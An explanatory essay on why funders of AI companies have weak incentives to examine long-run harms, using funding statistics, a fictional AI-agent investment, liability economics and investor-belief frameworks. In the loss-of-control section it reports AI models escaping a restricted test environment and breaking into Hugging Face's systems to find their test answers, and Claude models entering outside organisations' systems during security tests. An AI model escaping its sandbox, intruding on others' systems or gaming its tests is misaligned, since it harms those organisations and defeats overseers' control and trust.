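# What a Sponsor Should Ask About the Long-Run Consequences of AI Before Investing

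## Who pays for AI development and on what terms

Artificial intelligence is expensive to develop, and most companies that develop it spend other people's money. Their sponsors, meaning anyone who supplies that money, include investors, lenders, foundations and governments. Before committing, a sponsor normally carries out due diligence, an investigation of the company's accounts, customers, legal position and technology. For an AI company, this usually includes a capability demonstration, which shows what the system can do now, either live or through test scores. It does not show what the system may lead to in ten years for people outside the deal. How much a sponsor cares about that depends partly on what it gets for its money, how long it waits and what it can demand in the meantime.

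### How much money goes into AI

AI firms received 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, up from 30% in 2022, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That was $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Deals of more than $100 million made up about 73% of the AI total in 2025.

Investment in 2026 has been much larger. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites figures from the data company CB Insights showing $698.3 billion of venture investment in the first nine months, of which AI companies took $495.5 billion, or 71%. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of the world total. Both are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. CB Insights and the OECD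 count differently, so the 71% is not directly comparable with the OECD's 61%. But by CB Insights' own count, total venture investment roughly doubled in a year while AI investment grew 2.8 times, so AI's share a year earlier was about half.

Venture funding trackers agree more closely on AI investment than on investment in everything else. For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $102 billion for AI out of a total of $159 billion, or 64%, as reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). CB Insights counted nearly as much for AI, $103.3 billion, but a total of $187.2 billion, which makes AI's share 55%. The share was higher in the United States, where AI received 86% of the $412.7 billion invested in the first half of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate*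 (2026).

Large technology companies spend more than all the venture funds together. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI) expect capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on such investments than their operations brought in, and some are borrowing to cover the gap. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) also cites a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion, which still leaves out one class of private placement.

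Adding these totals together would count some activity more than once. If a technology company borrows money to build a data centre and rents it to a developer that pays with venture capital, the same activity appears in three sets of figures.

### What each kind of sponsor gets

The terms below are typical ones. Individual contracts vary a good deal, above all for the largest deals.

| Sponsor | What it receives | How long it waits | Usual rights |
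|---|---|---|---|
| Limited partner in a venture fund | Most of the fund's profit, after fees | Ten years or more | Regular reports; votes on a few matters of fund management |
| Venture fund | Shares with priority over ordinary shares if the company fails or sells cheaply | Until a sale or stock-market listing, often five to ten years | Company accounts; often a board seat; vetoes over some decisions |
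| Large technology company | Computing capacity, AI products, stakes in developers | No fixed term | Full control of its own projects; contract rights in other companies |
| Sovereign wealth or pension fund investing directly | Shares | Decades, if it chooses | Company accounts; sometimes a board seat |
| Lender | Interest and repayment | The term of the loan | Covenants; a claim on assets if the borrower defaults |
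| Public shareholder | Dividends and any rise in the share price | As long as it likes; it can sell on any trading day | Votes; published accounts; shareholder proposals |
| Foundation | Research or a public benefit, usually with no profit | One to five years for a typical grant | Progress reports; limits on how the grantee spends the money |
| Government | Technology, services, jobs, sometimes shares | From one budget year to decades | Audit; often a licence to use the results |

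A limited partner, such as a pension fund, puts money into a venture fund and leaves the choice of companies to the fund manager. It has little say after that, and in many legal systems it risks losing its protection from the fund's debts if it starts running the fund. In a 2026 column for Institutional Investor, Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension trustee, argues that limited partners learn only what fund managers choose to share. He adds that investors in private AI companies generally lack even the "thin but real" protections of public shareholders, such as votes. That description fits limited partners well but fund managers less so, because a manager who leads an investment can often bargain for a board seat and vetoes that few public shareholders have.

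Pension funds owe money to people who will retire decades from now, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, often have no end date. These sponsors have some of the longest investment horizons in finance. They can buy shares in AI developers directly, but when they invest through venture funds, they leave investment decisions to a manager with a horizon of about ten years.

Corporate investors also have a large part in venture deals. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that rounds with at least one corporate investor came to $149.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about two thirds of all venture investment. That figure covers each entire round, so the corporations' own contribution was smaller. These investors may want something other than a profit on their shares. Amazon, for example, owns part of Anthropic and also sells it computing power.

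A lender gets no share of a company's success beyond the agreed interest, so it bargains over what happens if the company fails. Its main tool is the covenant, a promise in a financing contract whose breach gives the funder a stated remedy, such as early repayment. In October 2026 banks marketed $5 billion of debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took the deal's high interest rates and a provision tied to credit ratings as evidence that lenders were skittish. Such terms protect repayment. They would cover harm to outsiders only if the harm also threatened the borrower's ability to pay, or if someone wrote that protection into the contract.

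Public shareholders have votes, but founders of technology companies often hold shares with extra votes and can then outvote everyone else. More of the industry is opening to public shareholders. SpaceX raised $75 billion in a listing in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic has also made a stock-market filing.

Foundations and governments can fund work that no investor would expect to profit from. They often pay in tranches, releasing each part of a grant or investment only when the recipient meets an agreed condition. Unlike other sponsors, governments can also pass laws that bind developers they have never funded.

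### How a venture fund makes its money

A typical fund is a partnership that lasts about ten years, though the partners can usually agree to extend it by a year or two. The manager spends roughly the first half of that time buying shares and the rest selling them, either to a larger company or on the stock market after a listing. The manager commonly takes a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund, plus 20% of the profit.

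Most of a fund's profit comes from very few companies. Suppose a fund has $300 million. Ten years of fees at 2% a year take $60 million and leave $240 million, enough for eight investments of $30 million. Four companies fail and return nothing. Two return $30 million each, one returns $90 million, and one returns $600 million. The fund collects $750 million, 80% of it from a single company. After the manager takes a fifth of the $450 million profit, the limited partners have $660 million, or 2.2 times what they put in. Without the $600 million company, they would have $150 million, half of what they put in.

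Investors call this pattern the power law, and it holds across the industry as well as within a fund. Exits (sales and listings) of venture-backed companies worldwide were worth $1.9 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, more than in any previous full year. KPMG attributed this largely to SpaceX's merger with xAI and its later listing. PitchBook (2026), which tracks private investment, warned in its report on the same quarter that "a few good exits do not make a great liquidity market".

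Many funds are still waiting to sell their shares. The US trade association NVCA (2026) counted 859 private companies worth over $1 billion each, with a combined value of $4.34 trillion. Exits in 2025 totaled $217 billion, and at that pace it would take twenty years to sell them all. A manager can leave early by selling shares to another investor, but the price may be poor. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reported a discount of 59.1% on shares in companies that had last raised money in 2021. A manager may therefore hold shares past the fund's planned end in year ten, though usually because no good buyer has appeared.

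### A fictional deal

Suppose the $300 million fund is in its third year and may invest $30 million in a company for a 10% stake, which values the company at $300 million. The company sells AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to hospitals and power companies. The agents maintain customers' software by searching the code for faults, writing repairs and installing them in running systems. The fund's manager has seen a demonstration but signed nothing, and the other terms are still open.

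The manager has about seven years to buy, hold and sell. New investors will probably buy shares during that time and dilute the fund's stake. If that stake falls from 10% to 7.5%, the company must be worth $8 billion at the sale for the fund to collect $600 million and have its one great success.

By the standards of 2026, this deal is large compared with the median venture deal but tiny compared with the biggest rounds. The median deal worldwide in the first nine months was $3.4 million, Kommersant reported, so the fund would be paying about nine times that amount. But rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of US venture money in the first half of the year, as Dina reported, and Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter was more than 2,000 times the size of this one. The fund is also small in its market. Five firms raised 73.1% of the new money committed to venture funds in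 the first quarter, and the next ten raised another 15.4%, according to PitchBook's first-quarter *Venture Monitor* (2026).

### What counts as a long-run consequence

A long-run consequence is an effect of an AI capability on people outside the deal that appears or grows over about ten years or more. It can be good. If the agents work, hospitals may have fewer computer failures, which would help patients with no connection to the fund. The harms that worry people most fall into five rough kinds.

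Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. In the fictional deal, agents with permission to change live systems might make changes that their operators neither intended nor noticed, at many power companies at once. Smaller failures have already happened. In July 2026, as Calvello recounts, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to their own test. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, and two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them. These episodes were brief and people regained control, so they are weak evidence about permanent loss of control but better evidence that a developer can fail to notice a loss of control while it is happening, which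 matters a great deal for agents inside a power company.

An AI system can be misused even when it works as intended. An agent that is good at finding faults in hospital software is useful to a criminal who wants to exploit them, and so are the access rights that hospitals give it.

The technicians who now maintain hospital software would lose work first. If hospitals also stop hiring beginners, there may be few experienced people to hire in ten years. That would make hospitals more dependent on systems nobody can check. By then, AI agents may have rewritten most of a hospital's code, and even if no single repair was a bad decision, the hospital could neither judge the repairs nor go back to doing them itself.

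Concentrated power is the hardest of the five to see when looking at a single deal. If a few companies come to run the software that hospitals and power grids depend on, they can set prices, refuse service or put pressure on governments. A 10% stake in one small company hardly changes that. But the fund makes its $600 million only if the company becomes very large, and one way to become very large is to dominate its market.

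### Responsible AI and AI safety

Many investors already have a policy on responsible AI, which usually means fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability in systems already in use. AI safety concerns whether AI systems behave as intended, including under stress and as they grow more capable, and whether developers prevent severe harm. Calvello argues in a column that investors have built working groups and stewardship programmes for responsible AI but almost nothing for the safety of frontier systems. The column gives examples but no count of investors, so "almost nothing" is an informed opinion.

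A company could do well on a responsible AI review and still do badly on a safety review. In a responsible AI review of the maintenance company, a reviewer would ask whether the agents can read patients' records, whether the company can explain a given repair, and who is accountable for a mistake. In a safety review, the reviewer would ask what an agent does when a repair fails halfway, whether an agent has ever worked around a restriction to finish a task, and whether the hospital could shut off every agent at once and keep running.

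Responsible AI and AI safety together do not cover all the long-run consequences. Calvello puts worker displacement under responsible AI, and loss of control clearly belongs under safety. Concentrated power doesn't fit well under either, so an investor with a policy on each could miss it.

Even within the labels, investors have little to measure with. *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI* (Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues, 2026), a post on the OECD's AI site that gives its writers' own views, uses a third term, "trustworthy AI", for systems that meet the OECD's principles. It reports that investors broadly agree with the aim but have no common disclosure framework or comparable indicators for telling which companies manage their risks well and which only promise to. The manager of the fictional fund can compare the maintenance company's revenue with that of a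 hundred others, but has no comparable figure for how its agents behave when something goes wrong.

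## Why sponsors have little reason to ask about long-run harm

The manager of the fictional fund could hire engineers to find out how the maintenance company's agents behave when something goes wrong. That would cost money and take several weeks, and the manager works for limited partners who want a return. The fund itself would pay for almost none of the damage from a distant disaster, so a manager who thinks only of the return has little reason to hire them.

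### What a disaster would cost the fund

Suppose there is a 1% chance that, ten years from now, a faulty repair spreads through hospitals and power companies and does $10 billion of harm to people outside the deal. The expected cost, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is $100 million. To compare that with money spent today, economists apply a discount rate, which works like an interest rate in reverse. At 2% a year, a low rate that a government might use, the $100 million is worth about $82 million now.

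The fund itself can lose no more than the $30 million it paid, because shareholders do not normally have to cover a company's debts. One percent of that is $300,000. Venture investors also discount the future more steeply, since they need high returns from their successes to make up for their failures. At 20% a year, the $300,000 is worth about $48,000 now.

The fund would arguably lose more than $30 million, because the company is more likely to do $10 billion of harm if it has grown large, and by then the stake might be worth the $600 million the manager hopes for.

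| Who bears the loss | Loss if it happens | 1% of that loss | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside the deal | $10 billion | $100 million | $82 million (at 2%) |
| The fund, counting what it paid | $30 million | $0.3 million | $48,000 (at 20%) |
| The fund, if its stake has grown | $600 million | $6 million | $970,000 (at 20%) |

On the fund's original stake, the cost to outsiders is about 1,700 times the cost to the fund. Most of that gap comes from the limit on the fund's losses, which reduces the fund's cost by a factor of 333. Its higher discount rate reduces that cost by another factor of five. If the manager used the 2% rate, the fund's expected loss would still be only $246,000, so a more patient investor would behave in much the same way.

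Suppose that $1 million of testing and redesign would halve the chance of the disaster. That reduction is worth $41 million to outsiders but $24,000 to the fund, or about $485,000 if the stake has grown, so the fund would lose money by paying for the work.

### Harm that nobody has to pay for

The company has more to lose than the fund, but its losses also have a limit. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such a limit affects behaviour. A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it is liable for. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability for an accident as if it were $30,000.

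In Shavell's model, a party spends x on care, and the probability of an accident that does harm L is p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a party with assets of y, less than L, can lose only y, even if it is liable for all the harm. If it cares only about its average result, it will minimise x + p(x)y. It stops spending on care once another dollar would reduce its own expected losses by less than a dollar, even if that dollar would reduce the victims' expected losses by several. A party with very few assets spends nothing on care. The maintenance company is worth $300 million and could do $10 billion of harm, so it has a financial reason to count only about three cents of each dollar of harm.

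The same limit can also lead a party to take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. This matters to sponsors because whether the activity happens often depends on their funding.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a party pays only if it took less than proper care. Taking proper care removes the liability, so a party will often take it even if its assets are somewhat less than the possible harm. Shavell assumes that courts set the standard of care at the best level for society. A court would first have to work out what proper care is for agents that rewrite hospital software.

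Judgment-proof parties also have little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined laws that require a party to hold enough assets or insurance before starting an activity. Such laws can reduce the problem, but they may also keep out firms with few assets, including most start-ups.

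Companies aren't liable for every harm they contribute to. If hospitals stop hiring beginners and in ten years nobody can check the agents' work, a court is unlikely to make the company pay damages. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Patients benefit if the agents prevent computer failures, for example, but the company earns only what the hospitals agree to pay. A sponsor that looks only at its own return may therefore put too little money into useful systems and too much into harmful ones.

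### Harm that comes after the sale

The calculation above assumes that the fund still owns its shares in year ten. But the fund plans to sell within about seven years, and a loss after the sale affects it only if the buyer paid less because of the risk. A buyer who would otherwise pay $8 billion for the company, but who sees a 1% chance of losing it all, might offer $80 million less. The fund's 7.5% share of that reduction would be $6 million. The buyer will ask for the reduction only if it knows about the risk, and a seller that has never tested the agents can honestly say it knows of no fault. If the seller tests them and finds one, it must either disclose it or hide it.

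Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, named the problem of short horizons in a speech about climate change, *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (Carney, 2015). He pointed out that the worst effects would come after the current business and political cycles had ended. They would also come too late for central banks to consider, since central banks look about two years ahead for monetary policy and about a decade ahead for financial stability. This leaves a cost that "the current generation has no direct incentive to fix". Carney argued that climate change may be too late to prevent by the time it threatens the financial system. In *A New Horizon*, Carney (2019) said that banks and investors also do not look far enough ahead.

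AI resembles climate change in one important way, which is that acting early costs less. Carney argued that this is true of climate change because the damage depends on emissions that build up over time. A hospital that uses AI can keep its technicians and old procedures fairly cheaply now, but would struggle to rebuild them after ten years without either.

Harm from AI could also come much sooner than the worst effects of climate change. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened while their investors still held their shares. If the disaster in the fictional deal came in year three, the fund would still own its stake, so its horizon would no longer protect it, but the limit on its losses would.

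### The fear of losing the deal

A manager who wants to ask about long-run harm may still worry that a rival will close the deal first. Suppose the manager thinks the company has a one-in-eight chance of returning $600 million and will otherwise return nothing. The expected proceeds are $75 million, which is $45 million more than the fund pays. If asking for safety tests raises the chance of losing the deal by two percentage points, and the next-best investment would only break even, the request costs the fund an expected $0.9 million. That is three times the $0.3 million it expects to lose in the disaster.

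*Due Diligence Dilemma*, by the law scholars Aran and Packin (2025), describes how this pressure works in practice. Its main case is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that raised over $2 billion from well-known investors and collapsed in 2022, when it turned out to have no proper bookkeeping. An earlier survey of nearly 900 venture investors had suggested that they were thorough, since they spent an average of 118 hours on each investment, took 83 days to close it and called ten references. Aran and Packin consider those figures out of date for the 2020s. At the height of the boom, investors cut back on reference calls and skipped background checks. They asked for formal legal opinions in about half of deals, down from three quarters three years earlier. The hedge fund Tiger Global sometimes finished its due diligence in days.

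Aran and Packin attribute the haste partly to the power law. About 6% of venture investments produce 60% or more of the returns, so missing one great company can cost more than backing several bad ones. Investors also compete to seem friendly to founders, and asking about a founder's vision seems friendlier than asking about the accounts. Many therefore assume that the well-known investors who already hold shares have done the checking, which the venture capitalist Bill Gurley called "proxy due diligence". Sequoia Capital invested $214 million in FTX without discovering its troubling ties to Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same founder.

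Limited partners seldom hold managers to account for such lapses. They rarely sue, and their contracts with the fund usually excuse honest mistakes, which is legal in Delaware, where most of these funds register. They may not even want more checking, because a limited partner with many holdings can absorb a few frauds if investing quickly also gets it into one huge success. Employees and customers cannot spread their losses like that, yet they often take a famous investor's money as a sign that someone has checked the company carefully. A hospital choosing maintenance agents could easily make the same mistake.

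Aran and Packin write mostly about fraud, where the investor's own money is at risk, and did not study long-run harm to outsiders. But investors who skip checks that would protect their own money have even less reason to pay for checks on harm to other people.

The pressure eases when money is scarce, but money is not scarce now for the leading AI companies. Half of US venture money in 2025 went into 0.05% of deals, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). PitchBook also found that five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The maintenance company is not one of them, so its investors may have more time.

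### Customers who pay for safety

A hospital loses money when its software fails, so it may pay more for agents that fail less often. Oliver Nixon of Reframe Venture, a group that promotes responsible investment, makes this case in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. He argues that large companies' purchasing rules are making responsible AI a condition of sale, especially in healthcare, defence and finance.

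Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a mathematical model of how far such demand can go. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with a chatbot that may give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. An accident costs the agency money, through a damaged reputation or a fine. The decisions come in this order:

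1. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone in the model looks ahead to the later stages, so Tsoy solves it backwards from the last stage. A firm's cost per unit is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The cost with perfect training is a, and b sets how much accidents add to it. A higher β means accidents fall faster as data grows. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps a firm less than data about its own work.

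A firm adds data until the last item costs as much as it saves. This sets the firm's target for total safety, and the firm supplies whatever part of it the provider does not. If the provider does more, the firms do less by the same amount, so total safety rises only once the provider exceeds the firms' target by itself.

Competition between the firms raises the target. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so its gain is mostly profit that its rivals lose. With five firms, β equal to 1, and products halfway along Tsoy's scale from unrelated to identical, the formulas give a target about 53% above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. This is still about 3% below the best level for firms and consumers together, and that benchmark leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. If the products are nearly identical, the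 target can rise above that benchmark too. But competition also cuts profits, and adding firms lowers the target.

The provider has a weaker incentive because, although its training helps every firm, it bargains with them one at a time and gets only part of the gain. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the fee is a flat subscription and ρ is one half. As long as the firms still add data of their own, the provider uses about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference at a higher cost. They would be better off jointly paying the provider to do more, but separate bargaining does not produce that payment.

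Tsoy also tried making the provider liable for accidents. If a law only moves part of the firms' liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it mainly lowers profits, which can reduce safety spending.

Tsoy's model is theoretical and uses no data on real companies. It assumes that the firms are alike and that AI does not drive any of them out of business, and it explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. It also doesn't include bankruptcy or a ten-year delay. Most importantly, it assumes that accidents cost the firm money, so it applies only to harm that costs the buyer money. For the maintenance company, that would include a crashed hospital system but not a criminal using the agents' access to attack someone else. Hospitals in different cities also compete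 less than travel agencies do, so pressure from rivals would probably be weaker.

A count of published research suggests that companies favour the kinds of safety that customers notice. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. None dealt specifically with the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study them. But a company that runs thousands of agents in connected systems would need that research. The count also misses unpublished work and is old for a fast-moving field.

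### Lawsuits and owners of the whole market

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm decades later. Carney told insurers in 2015 that asbestos alone would cost their industry about $85 billion in the United States. Such claims fall on whoever still owns or insures the company by then, and a venture fund will usually have sold its stake. Some claimants sue the early investors directly. Aran and Packin describe a 2023 class action against Sequoia and two other firms, which alleged that their money and public praise had lent FTX credibility. If courts regularly accepted such claims, the fictional fund could lose more than its $30 million. But the legal standards for outsiders' claims against venture investors are still at an early stage.

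The harm would reach some investors even without a lawsuit. A large pension fund often owns a small part of nearly every listed company, so it loses money when one company damages others. Suppose a pension fund supplied 10% of the venture fund's money and also owns 1% of all listed companies. If half of the $10 billion in harm falls on those companies, the pension fund would lose $50 million through its other shares and at most $3 million through the venture fund's original stake. Spreading its money widely limits the pension fund's loss when one start-up fails, but doesn't protect it from the damage that start-up does to its other holdings.

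Fehlinger (2025), in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, reported that 75% of limited partners surveyed in America and Europe saw the harmful side effects of data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI* gives a similar figure, apparently from the same survey, for the share worried about systemic risks across fund managers' portfolios.

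Acting on that worry is harder for them. The pension fund in the example does not choose the venture fund's companies. If it pressed the manager to pay for safety tests, it would bear the cost and get 1% of the benefit to other listed companies. It probably also owns shares in large AI developers and would lose money if safety work slowed their growth.

### What venture investors believe and do

*Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) found that 73% of 56 venture investors believed companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Among those with more than five years' experience, 83% did. Reframe Venture conducted the survey with ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute between September 2025 and February 2026, and the team also interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners.

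Their own firms were much less prepared. Only 14% rated their firm's AI risk assessment as good, and 27% felt they had enough in-house expertise, Nixon reports in ImpactAlpha. But 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance questions in general. Fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence, according to UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026). If everyone answered every question, about 41 people expected responsible companies to do better, and 8 thought their own firm assessed AI risk well.

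The survey is small, and its respondents chose to take part. Late in 2025 the organisers had 50 replies, wanted 100, and were still looking for volunteers through a newsletter, Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025). Investors who read that newsletter and answer its survey probably care about responsible AI more than most, so the 73% is likely too high for the whole industry. The 14% could be too high or too low, because interested investors may be better prepared than others or may judge themselves more harshly. The organisers also have a stake in the result, since they promote responsible AI and Reframe Venture runs training on it.

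The survey is even weaker evidence about severe risks. Although 84% of respondents worried that AI could disempower the people who use it, most of the published results concern responsible AI as a business advantage. An investor can believe that careful data handling wins customers without having a view on whether anyone could shut off the AI agents in a power company.

### When a developer needs capital

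A developer might keep to its principles regardless of what its sponsors want. Anthropic has recently held firm in some cases and given way in others.

The clearest case of capital changing a policy came in July 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, and had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The American Bazaar linked the decision to the need for capital to stay competitive, and noted that Anthropic had previously turned down Saudi money. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the decision an "ethical reversal". The change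 concerned whose money the company would accept, not how it tests its models.

Anthropic then changed its safety policy in February 2026, though the link to capital is less direct. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that promise. The company now commits to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts, and to delaying development only under certain conditions, according to a TIME report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

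Anthropic blamed the change on its competitors and weak regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that promises by one company alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost quoted it as citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic did not mention investors in these explanations. A developer that paused while its rivals kept going would probably find it harder to raise money, so capital may have played a part, but that is a guess about motives and doesn't show that any sponsor asked for the change.

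Within days of that change, Anthropic accepted a commercial risk to keep a different policy. It insisted on two exceptions to how the US Department of War could use its models, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic planned to sue but still wanted to work with the department within those exceptions. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the following quarter, so the dispute did not deter its sponsors.

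## Deciding what the sponsor wants and whether its money can obtain it

A sponsor that wants to ask about long-run harm must first decide which answers would satisfy it, and few have. In October 2026 a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion in assets published joint expectations for how companies govern AI, including board oversight and impact assessments. But Caldecott (2026) points out in *What do investors believe about AI?* that the coalition took no position on the questions that divide investors, including whether the most capable models should be open and who should bear the cost when AI displaces human work. A company could therefore meet all the expectations with a policy that half the coalition dislikes.

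### Fifteen questions and seven kinds of investor

Caldecott works on Silicon Boundaries, a project of the University of Oxford and Theia Finance Labs. Its October 2026 research note, *What do you believe about AI?*, contains fifteen questions for investors, each with two possible answers. Five concern the most capable models, such as whether progress should slow down and whether developers should submit to independent audits. Three concern power, such as whether competition authorities should stop the industry from concentrating in a few alliances of AI labs and cloud providers. The other seven concern how people use AI, including military work and whether creators should have to consent before developers train models on their work.

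Fifteen questions with two possible answers each allow 32,768 sets of beliefs, but an investor's answers tend to be correlated. The project therefore describes seven types of investor, each of which puts one risk first. The last column of the table below applies these types to the fictional maintenance company.

| Type | Risk it puts first | What it might ask the maintenance company |
|---|---|---|
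| Safety first | Catastrophe and loss of control | Can a power company stop every agent at once? |
| Security first | A rival power gaining a decisive lead | Could a hostile state copy the agents or steal their access? |
| Fairness first | Harm already reaching workers, children, information and communities near data centres | What will happen to the technicians? |
| Growth first | Moving too slowly and losing the benefits | How soon can more hospitals have the agents? |
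| Power spread | Control by a few firms or states | Can a hospital move to another supplier? |
| Self-reliance | Dependence on foreign models, chips and clouds | Whose model do the agents run on? |
| Capital discipline | Investment running far ahead of returns | Does each contract cover its computing costs? |

The project drew these types from public debate, so they don't show how many investors hold each set of beliefs. They are more useful for finding out where people within a fund disagree.

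Suppose a safety-first manager and a growth-first manager are considering the maintenance company, and both accept the earlier estimate of a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The safety-first manager offers the $30 million only if the company first proves that customers can shut off the agents and keep operating without them. The growth-first manager thinks the agents will prevent enough hospital failures to outweigh the expected $82 million of harm, and invests now. They disagree about how much good the agents will do and how much weight a small chance of catastrophe deserves, though neither is mistaken about the technology.

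Writing these views down before meeting the founders helps because the manager has no deal to lose yet. A useful statement also includes how much money and time the fund would give up to reduce a risk. For example, the fund might write that it will give up $1 million and wait three months to halve the risk of a failure that spreads across power companies. "We take safety seriously" alone doesn't help the manager decide what to do when a rival fund offers to sign on Friday.

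### Four futures for the same deal

The same project offers four scenarios, which *Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026) adapts from a climate-risk framework. Two risks define the scenarios. Transition risk is the chance that AI investments lose value, and societal risk is the chance that AI's contribution to instability comes to outweigh its benefits.

| Scenario | Transition risk | Societal risk | What happens |
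|---|---|---|---|
| Goldilocks | Low | Low | Benefits more than offset the harm, and losses are those of an ordinary business cycle |
| Luddite | High | Low | Regulation, public backlash and poor economics hold AI back |
| Gilded Cage | Low | High | AI spreads without limits and does serious harm, but the technology contains the political and economic fallout |
| Icarus | High | High | AI spreads without limits, society suffers and the expected profits fail to appear |

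A fund that looks only at its return would worry about Luddite and Icarus, where it might lose its $30 million. In Gilded Cage it could collect its $600 million while hospitals lose the ability to maintain their own software. Ordinary due diligence is most likely to miss this scenario, because nothing goes wrong for the investor.

The scenarios can help a sponsor say which future it is trying to avoid, but not how likely that future is, because Thomä and Caldecott assign them no probabilities. In March 2026 they were still preparing definitions and thresholds for the boundaries, and they acknowledge that the science is less settled than it is for carbon.

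### Whether refusing the deal changes anything

Suppose the manager refuses to invest because of what it finds. If there is a 90% chance that another fund fills the $30 million gap, the refusal removes $3 million from the company in expectation. Even if the company would close without the money, the refusal prevents only a tenth of the $82 million in expected harm to outsiders, or $8.2 million. It also removes a tenth of whatever good the agents would have done.

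Setting conditions could reduce the harm more than refusing to invest. If the company accepts the $1 million of testing and redesign from the earlier example, the expected harm falls by half. If it declines, the manager can still refuse to invest, with the same effect as refusing at the start. Considering only the harm, conditions are better than refusal when they would reduce the risk by a larger percentage than the chance that refusal stops the company. Here, conditions would reduce the risk by 50%, and refusal has a 10% chance of stopping the company. If another fund were only 50% likely to step in, the two options would be equal.

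This reasoning works only if the manager is prepared to leave. It also depends on the 90%, which nobody can observe directly, though the manager can ask how many other funds have made offers and how much cash the company has left. Refusing may also change that figure. A quiet refusal mostly helps the next fund in line, but Aran and Packin found that many investors rely on each other's due diligence, so a well-known fund that refuses publicly and explains why could scare off others.

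Some sponsors would refuse anyway because they don't want to profit from something they think is wrong. That is a coherent reason, but they shouldn't count the refusal as preventing harm.

### What economists have found about selling and staying

A sponsor that already owns shares can sell them or keep them and press for change. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two using a theoretical model in which companies can pay to avoid harming outsiders. In the model, when investors who care about the harm sell, the share price falls a little and investors who don't care buy the shares, which undoes much of the effect of selling.

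Voting works better in the model because each shareholder pays only a small part of the cost. For example, a company might be able to spend $1 million to prevent $41 million of harm. A shareholder with 0.01% of the company would pay $100 of the cost. If that shareholder values a dollar to other people at just one cent, the net gain of about $40 million to everyone else is worth about $400,000 to them, so they vote for the spending. The spending is therefore approved if a majority of shareholders are slightly concerned about other people.

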